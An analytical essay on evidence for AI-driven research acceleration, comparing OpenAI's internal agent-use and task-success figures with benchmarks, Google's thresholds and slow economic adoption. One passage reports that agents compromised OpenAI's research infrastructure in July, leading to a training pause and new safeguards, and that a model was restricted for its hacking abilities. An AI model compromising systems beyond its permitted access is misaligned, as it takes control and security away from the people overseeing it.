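OpenAI has released two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). Both use "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. In October, the average was 5.7 agent-days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

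OpenAI also calculates what this use would cost an outside customer. The table combines its August figures, Willison's (2026) description of its earlier chart, and the October figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September row is worked out from the October figures and their growth over the month. The last column is for a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use.

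| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Heavy user, per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | – |
| July | about $160 | – |
| August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,500 | about $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. This figure helps fill a gap Cunningham and colleagues noticed, the lack of public data on how much companies spend on running AI to do research. But OpenAI pays less than its list prices, and some of the growth comes from staff switching to more expensive models. Willison guesses that the jump after July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

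None of these figures measures useful work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI counts how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a breakthrough in that time.

The amount of code and the number of experiments are slightly closer measures of results. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the November charts as showing about eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. In August that number was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the supply of chips had also grown a lot. The number would level off if researchers now had more ideas than chips to test them on. But the count doesn't show whether the experiments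 have become larger or better chosen.

The reports also show some changes in how people spend their time. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Staff say that agents are now very good at this troubleshooting. Work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributes this to hiring, staff changing teams and a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

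### How often do the agents succeed?

To measure success, OpenAI has an AI agent read records of researchers' sessions with coding agents. The AI reviewer estimates how long each task would have taken a person and looks for evidence that the work succeeded or failed. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. The table shows how often the coding agents finished tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
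|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the rise. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also overstate the agents' abilities if harder tasks are also harder to judge.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The other 75 percent can include tasks that agents completed with some help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in calling it a failure rate. In the six months before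 the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

AI's weakness in inference code matters for the feedback loop, because better inference code is one way to run more AI researchers on the same chips. The code's speed is also easy to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues would expect AI to be especially good at improving it.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of low-quality output. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

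### Is OpenAI's progress speeding up?

A survey in the November report gives a rough estimate of what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power.

If 60 people with the agents are as good as 100 without them, each person with the agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. Cotra assumed for Anthropic that labour and experiment compute count equally. Under the same assumption, the headcount answer implies that the agents make research about 1.3 times faster (1/√0.6), and the computing answer implies about 1.2 times (1/√0.7). Cotra estimated a speedup of 2 to 3 times for algorithmic progress at Anthropic. The survey may understate the benefit, since people might have imagined losing their least useful colleagues,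 or using slightly older agents instead of none.

Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's data should make us less confident in METR's finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large and visible effect at OpenAI too. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's records don't clearly show that the effect is missing. OpenAI's eightfold rise in code matches Anthropic's, and by Kwa's method would imply a labour uplift of about 2.5.

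OpenAI also tracks its output with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models show no clear acceleration on the public index. Their scores rose by about 18 points a year from September 2024 (o1-mini, about 137) to April 2025 (o3, 147), then by about 14 points a year to GPT-6 Astra, which came out by early September 2026 and scored 166. Epoch AI likewise finds that the best score among all companies' models has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models. Scores for public models would not show a recent acceleration in unreleased ones, which were an important part of METR's evidence at Anthropic.

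### The automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's definition of an intern sets no required success rate. An agent that finishes about a third of day-long tasks alone probably finishes a smaller share of tasks that take several days. But an intern can ask for help, and the definition allows for human direction. The claim is plausible on those terms, though such an agent is still far from a system that a company could leave to do research by itself.

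People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of types of research work. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output.

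One of these human decisions slowed research in July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it added safeguards. In August it restricted work on Astra again because of the model's hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers switched to other models, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. Restrictions on a single model may therefore redirect research more than they slow it.

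### Google's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion than OpenAI does. In October, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Google has two warning thresholds for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. The Argon model card, which summarizes how Google built and tested the model, lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. FutureSearch estimates about a 31 percent chance that Google will report crossing one of them before the end of 2027.

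Companies have reasons to overstate or understate AI's contribution in such reports. OpenAI had publicly promised an AI research intern by September, while Google would probably have to adopt stricter safeguards if its AI crossed a threshold. Even so, Google's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has doubled the pace of progress at every leading company.

### Twelve minutes or 26 hours?

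Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these records undermine the case for an imminent takeoff. In November he compared the tasks that agents complete in OpenAI's and Google's daily work with the much longer tasks that benchmarks imply they can complete.

Naam's benchmark figure comes from estimates that convert a model's ECI score into the horizon it would have on METR's tasks. For the best AI on 1 September, this gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's daily work and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

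His smaller ratios are fairer, because they use ECI scores for the same models that produced the companies' data. They put the benchmark horizon at 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's. If OpenAI's horizon is again 12 minutes, the benchmark horizon is about six and a half hours. The original AI 2027 scenario does worse, with ratios of 111 and 114.

We can roughly check the OpenAI figure by fitting METR's type of curve to the success rates above. Suppose that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. A curve through 46 and 35 percent reaches 50 percent at about 2.2 hours. It is also quite flat, with a slope b of about 0.66, so success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter. It reaches 80 percent at:

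2.2 hours × 0.25^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes

This is close to Naam's figure of 12 minutes. For a task of 24 hours, or three working days, the same curve gives a success rate of about 17 percent. That is a rough guide to how often OpenAI's research intern would finish such a task alone.

| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
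| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast, based on the 80 percent horizon between June and October. The table supports him at 80 percent but much less at 50 percent, where the horizon doubles every five months, only moderately slower than METR's 3.6 months. Agents have become much better at long tasks but are still unreliable at short ones.

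The 80 percent figures are also far less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. If October's curve were as steep as March's and still passed through 46 percent, its 80 percent horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, since a high score is a poor guide to how long a task a model can complete. But the gap is also large on METR's measurements, where the best models' horizon is about forty hours, 18 times the 50 percent horizon of 2.2 hours in OpenAI's daily work.

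Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. If those researchers would finish METR's tasks three times as fast as a newcomer, forty hours would become about thirteen and the ratio would fall from 18 to 6. Messier instructions and stricter standards in real work could explain much of the rest, but an automated researcher would have to overcome those obstacles too.

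Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by three points on the software version of the ECI, which is about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. METR's time horizons grow by about 60 percent in that time, far too little to explain a 33-fold gap. But Anthropic's unreleased models could have a larger lead, and a takeoff would require only one company.

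Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to company data reported by The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI allowed no human help for its 46 percent figure, so the two can't be compared directly. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure.

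The third objection is that some of the tasks in the companies' records may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use a system it has no permission to access. METR's tasks are much less likely to be impossible, because its staff design them to be solvable. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 80 percent of the time, and its 80 percent horizon wouldn't measure its ability. The table shows how October's horizons change if we leave out impossible tasks.

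| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10 percent | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20 percent | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30 percent | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If 30 percent are impossible, the horizon at 80 percent success is nearly five times as long, at 78 minutes. This would close much of the gap, but it is still about a fifth of the six and a half hours implied by the matching benchmark estimate. OpenAI could settle the question by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

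### People delegate harder work as agents improve

The tasks also keep changing, and this problem affects the growth rate most. METR can give old and new models the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers give new models whatever they need done that week, and probably choose more ambitious tasks as the agents improve.

Suppose that in spring, agents succeed at 40 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of difficult ones, and that 80 percent of the tasks people delegate are routine. The overall success rate is 34 percent. By autumn, the agents succeed at 70 percent of routine tasks and 30 percent of difficult ones, but only 40 percent of the delegated tasks are routine. The overall rate has risen by just 12 points, to 46 percent, although the agents have improved by 30 points on routine tasks and 20 on difficult ones.

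There is good evidence that people delegate longer tasks over time. OpenAI studied individual Codex users between December 2025 and May 2026. By the end, 81 percent had asked for something that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70 percent for something that would take more than an hour. The share asking for more than eight hours' work grew fastest, from a low base. OpenAI groups its success rates by task length, which partly corrects for this shift, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

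Success rates could also overstate how much the models have improved. Researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and how to describe them clearly, which would raise success rates even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI could separate these effects from improvement in the models by giving each new model the same set of real requests from March. Until a company does this, its internal records are better evidence of how useful agents are today than of how fast they are improving.

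### What if Naam is right?

If horizons in real work are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grow equally fast, the consequences for a takeoff are fairly small. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons in real work would reach any given length about 18 months after horizons on benchmarks did. For example, an automated AI researcher might arrive in 2029 instead of 2027.

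Slower growth would matter much more. Starting from October's figures, a 50 percent horizon that doubled every five months would reach forty hours in mid-2028, while an 80 percent horizon that doubled every 19 months would reach it in late 2037. Both dates assume the recent trend continues, and the second rests on the less certain 80 percent figures.

Whether research needs 50 or 80 percent reliability depends on how much a failure sets the work back. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks, the agents finish 46 percent of them, and checking each result takes half an hour. The agents save about 14 hours of work, and the researcher spends 5 hours checking. Unreliable agents can speed up research a great deal while people supervise them, so Naam could be right about horizons and METR could still be right that AI has sped up research at Anthropic.

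Removing the people is harder because errors build up. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only 11 percent of the time. An agent that catches and fixes its own mistakes can do much better, especially when it can test each step easily. But a mistake in the design of a large training run might not show up until the company has used thousands of chips for weeks, so people would have a strong reason to keep checking those designs even after agents take over most of the coding.

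## Does slow adoption count against a takeoff?

Researchers at the leading AI companies now rely heavily on AI agents, but three quarters of American workplaces don't use AI, and economists can barely detect its effect on productivity. This slow adoption suggests that the wider economy will take years to change, but it is much weaker evidence against a takeoff, because a takeoff could begin inside a few companies that already use AI heavily. Slow adoption could still delay a takeoff, mainly by leaving those companies without enough money for chips.

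### How many firms and workers use AI?

In the US Census Bureau's latest survey, 25.0 percent of workplaces reported using AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Overall adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

The long-run trend is harder to interpret because the Bureau changed its question. Tabarrok explains in *AI and Employment* (2026) that the Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking whether firms used AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. On the new question, adoption has risen by about 7 points in a year.

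Other surveys give much higher figures. The table compares the Census figure with those from Gallup (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026), Northeastern University (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026) and McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as using AI | Share |
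|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US workplaces | Any business function, past two weeks | 25 percent |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | At least a few times a year | 53 percent |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | Every day | 16 percent |
| Northeastern, summer 2026 | US workers, including the self-employed | At least once a month | 45 percent |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Executives and staff in many countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90 percent |

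The Census figure is low partly because it gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as an insurer with thousands. Suppose 90 firms employ ten people each, ten firms employ a thousand each, and only the large ones use AI. Ten percent of firms then use AI, but they employ 92 percent of the workers. There is also a gap within individual industries such as American finance, where about 30 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025 while 63 percent of workers were using it, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*.

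Some people also use AI at work before their employer has adopted it. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that half of the employees Gallup surveyed in February said they used AI in their jobs, but only 41 percent said their organisation had adopted it. McKinsey's figure is high because more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over a billion dollars in yearly revenue, which are rare among the workplaces the Census Bureau surveys.

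All these figures measure how widely AI has spread. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve one email a month counts as much in the Northeastern figure as someone who runs ten agents all day.

### Wide but shallow

The few surveys that measure how much people use AI show that most use is light. In the Northeastern survey of 38,375 adults, 33 percent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but those workers accounted for over half of the hours saved.

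Census data show a similar pattern among firms. Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. Of the firms that used generative AI, 85 percent mentioned writing or editing documents and email, and only 13 percent mentioned coding. About a tenth of adopters said AI had taken over a task that an employee used to do. Among those, the share reporting that AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. Adopters make up about a fifth of all firms, so roughly one firm in 700 now reports AI taking over a large number of tasks.

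Large companies have gone further than smaller ones. In McKinsey's survey, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with over a billion dollars in revenue said they were expanding the use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. A survey of executives by economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and outside colleagues also found adoption "widespread but shallow" (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*).

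### Where are the profits and the productivity?

Eighty percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its effect significant. Both of these profit shares were about the same as in 2025.

People's estimates of the time they save with AI are hard to reconcile with national statistics. If the heaviest users in the Northeastern survey save ten hours a week and account for 55 percent of the total time saved, the average American worker saves about 1.6 hours a week, or 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If workers had used all this time to produce more, productivity growth would have been more than a percentage point higher in each year since ChatGPT appeared, and economists would probably have noticed.

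Recent studies have found little evidence that AI has raised productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but it also did so before generative AI.

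Workers may be overestimating how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment did. Executives seem to overestimate too, since Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The saved time may also do little for the firm if the finished work then waits a week for approval.

So far, AI has affected national output mostly through construction and the stock market. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 75 percent of that went on imports, which don't add to American output. The construction boom has therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including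 the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These figures leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

### Few layoffs so far

Effects on employment are also small. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Another 2.3 percent reported an increase, and 2.0 percent a decrease.

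Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. This count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Outside manufacturing, employment growth is weaker in industries with higher AI adoption, a pattern Goldman calls statistically significant. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI reduces the hiring of young workers more than it causes layoffs.

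Announced layoffs are a poor guide to the trend in automation. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). So AI might be able to do many jobs for some time before employment figures show it.

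More executives have predicted job cuts from AI than have later reported them. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39 percent.

### Revenue tells a different story

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, which is an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could continue, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers.

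Revenue can grow this quickly while adoption rises slowly because existing customers are buying more. If a software company moves from $20-a-month chatbot subscriptions to $200-a-month coding agents, revenue from that company rises tenfold, but the Census Bureau still counts one workplace using AI. McKinsey's Michael Chui says companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

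Revenue is also harder to fake than a survey answer, since people don't usually keep paying for something useless. But high spending may reflect hopes rather than results. Sixty percent of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year, but only 37 percent have seen any effect on profit.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

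They divide technological change into stages that move at different speeds. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses language models as an example of invention, and a code editor built on one as an example of innovation, which turns an invention into a product. Diffusion, the last stage, begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps and continues as people and organisations adapt to what it makes possible.

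A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Suppose a new model can read medical scans better than any doctor. Someone still has to build a product that works with hospital records, regulators have to approve it, and hospitals have to decide who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes. A model that is twice as good won't halve the time any of this takes. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan list the need to build products, change how organisations work and navigate regulation as limits on how quickly a new ability affects the economy.

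Adoption can be slow even when nothing prevents it. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that on a given day fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users had been choosing its more capable reasoning models, which were already available to them, according to the publisher O'Reilly.

This theory doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. Rapid AI progress in 2026 is therefore compatible with their account of the economy, and AI's slow spread through workplaces fits it well.

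They have since put more emphasis on how large the eventual changes could be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves. They also don't dismiss recursive self-improvement, and list its prospects among the subjects that need more evidence.

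### Forty years of electric motors

Electricity is the standard example of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Many early adopters gained little from electricity because they replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building.

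The large gains came when factories put a small motor in each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of crowding them around a central shaft, and could build cheaper factories on a single floor. But this meant replacing buildings that still had decades of use left, and training managers who had only known steam. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

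The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a general version of this pattern, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make ten units a month. It takes 20 of them off production to redesign its work around a new technology, so output falls from 1,000 units to 800. Measured productivity drops by 20 percent, because the statistics mostly leave out the value of the redesign. Two years later all 100 are back in production and make 15 units each, and measured productivity is 50 percent above where it started. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look roughly like a J.

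Weak productivity figures could therefore mean that firms are busy preparing for large gains. The Census data don't support this for most firms, since 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing, and a firm that hasn't started to reorganise isn't in the dip of the J-curve. A small group may be further along. Nearly three quarters of the companies that reported the largest profits from AI told McKinsey that they had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. That doesn't prove that redesign caused the profits, but the pattern fits the history of electricity.

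AI might spread faster than electricity did. Software reaches a new user in minutes, and nobody has to tear down a factory to install it. A capable enough AI might also plan the new way of working, write the software and train the staff, which an electric motor couldn't do. Or it might fit into the old way of working, as a new employee does. But it would still need permission to see patients' records or sign off a bridge, and the people who give that permission may take years to trust it.

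### Adoption where it matters for a takeoff

People who expect a takeoff soon can accept nearly all of this. Their argument only requires AI to spread within AI research, where the companies that develop the models are also the first to use them and don't have to wait for a product launch, a sale or regulatory approval. Within about five months, OpenAI's agents went from working fewer hours than its researchers to working nearly six times as many.

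National surveys could completely miss the automation of research at AI companies. Suppose the leading American AI companies employ 10,000 researchers in a workforce of 160 million. Gallup's February poll reached 23,717 employees, so it would have included one or two of these researchers on average. The Census Bureau counts workplaces, so an office where agents do almost all the research would count the same as a florist that uses a chatbot to write captions.

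Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar exception for misuse. In their May essay, they point out that slow diffusion gives little protection against it, because an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. An AI company is in much the same position when it uses its latest model for its own research.

Narayanan has said that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns. He is partly right, because an AI company is also an organisation with habits, reviews and disputes over who gets the chips. But these bottlenecks are inside a few companies that have a strong incentive to remove them, and we can't learn how quickly they will do so from a survey of dentists and builders.

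Low adoption can also count against a takeoff because it suggests that AI is less capable than its test scores indicate. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, not even translation or customer support. Companies would love to automate these jobs, so slow institutions can't fully explain why none has managed it. The more likely explanation is that models are still unreliable without supervision, which would also hold back an automated researcher. This is only partial evidence against a takeoff, because AI's poor ability to learn on the job matters less in research that a company can test by computer than in an office with many unwritten rules.

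### Do AI companies need the rest of the economy?

AI companies can't improve their models indefinitely without customers, because chips cost far more than the companies have earned. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that one gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years and the rest of the data centre lasts twenty, each gigawatt costs about $6 billion a year before electricity and interest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, which would have paid for a little over three gigawatts and left nothing for electricity, interest or staff.

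Investors and lenders have covered much of the difference. In 2020, five big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together spent about $97 billion on capital investments. By 2025 the yearly total was over $400 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash these companies earn from their operations. More of the money now has to come from outside, often through loans and leases whose risks are hard to see. If customers stopped increasing their spending, lenders could quickly cut their lending.

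Slow adoption is a much better argument against a takeoff that requires years of further growth in computing power than against one that is already close. A company that automated its research in 2027 would do so mostly with chips that it or its partners had already ordered, so disappointing sales to insurers and retailers that year would come too late to stop it. A company that needed until 2032, and ten times as many chips, would have to keep convincing investors to fund it for another five years.

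Even then, the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of revenue, because a minority of heavy users could supply the money needed, just as 9 percent of workers account for most of the time saved. Rapid adoption could also slow AI research in the short run, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips.

AI companies also need feedback from real work. They can generate much of their own for programming and AI research, but not for nursing, negotiating or running a warehouse. Slow adoption in those fields deprives the companies of records, complaints and corrections that would help them train better models. This might produce a takeoff in which AI is far better than people at research and software but mediocre at jobs it had little training data on. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about whether such an AI would soon learn the other jobs.

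### Why nearly free thinking wouldn't make everything cheap

Even if AI became superhuman at all computer work, national output might grow only moderately at first. Most products need several kinds of work, and the kinds that AI can't do would hold back the rest.

Suppose a hospital spends $300 per patient on diagnosis, scheduling and paperwork, and $700 on physical care. With a budget of $1 million, it treats 1,000 patients. If AI makes the first kind of work ten times cheaper, the cost per patient falls from $1,000 to $730 and the hospital can treat about 1,370 patients. If that work becomes free, the cost falls to $700 and the hospital can treat about 1,430. All its spending then goes on physical care, so however much AI improves at the other work, the hospital can treat more patients only if physical care gets better or cheaper.

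The table applies the same calculation to a whole economy that needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. It shows how many times more the economy could produce with the same resources.

| Share of costs that AI can take over | Those tasks become 10 times cheaper | Those tasks become free |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |

If AI eliminated 30 percent of costs over ten years, growth would be about 3.6 percentage points a year higher during that time. That would be an extraordinary decade, but far from explosive growth. The calculation also assumes that people whose work AI takes over move into the work that remains. If a hospital's clerks can't retrain as nurses, the hospital will save money but won't treat many more patients.

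Assuming fixed proportions is pessimistic. People could buy more of what AI makes cheap, such as software and entertainment, and less of everything else. AI might also invent treatments that need less physical care, or robots that provide it. A takeoff that led to cheap, capable robots would remove many of the weak links, although people would still have to build the robots' first factories. The argument therefore implies a limit on how much growth AI can cause while important tasks still need people, but it doesn't show how long they will need them.

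Forecasters disagree about how much these limits matter. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. They asked how likely extreme events were, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when both groups were told to assume that AI progress had tripled in speed. The experts mostly took this to imply AGI and enormous economic change, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent it. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still expect very different economic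 outcomes.

### Christiano's test today

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, and fast otherwise. Output currently grows by about 3 percent a year, or 13 percent in four years. At that rate it takes about 23 years to double, so neither kind of takeoff is visible.

A slow takeoff would have to show up in these figures very soon to be well under way by the end of 2030. Output would double in the four years from January 2027 only if growth averaged 19 percent a year. If growth stayed at 3 percent in 2027 and 2028, it would have to reach 37 percent in both 2029 and 2030. With fixed proportions, as in the hospital example, and other growth at 3 percent, AI would have to take over, within those four years, tasks that make up about 44 percent of the world's costs. The AI boom has so far added about a quarter of a percentage point a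 year to growth in the United States, mostly through data-centre spending and rising share prices.

This makes a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, very unlikely before 2031. It is only weak evidence against a fast one, because growth could stay at 3 percent until shortly before output doubled in a year, and AI could become superintelligent inside a company before output changed at all. Anyone reassured by ordinary growth figures is therefore assuming that economic change would come before or alongside a takeoff, which is disputed.

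### Which figures would be evidence?

Many adoption figures could stay low throughout the early part of a takeoff, including the share of small firms using AI, the share of employees who use it every day, national productivity and unemployment. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI, and for lasting changes in employment among exposed workers. These are good signs that AI is transforming the economy, but they would probably appear later than a change in AI research.

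A long stall in the leading AI companies' revenue would be much stronger evidence against a takeoff, especially if spending on coding agents stopped growing while their benchmark scores kept rising. Programming is the paid work closest to AI research, and software firms adopt new tools quickly. If they tried the best agents and went back to hiring people, the benchmarks would probably be missing something that AI research also needs. At the moment, they seem to be using agents more. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

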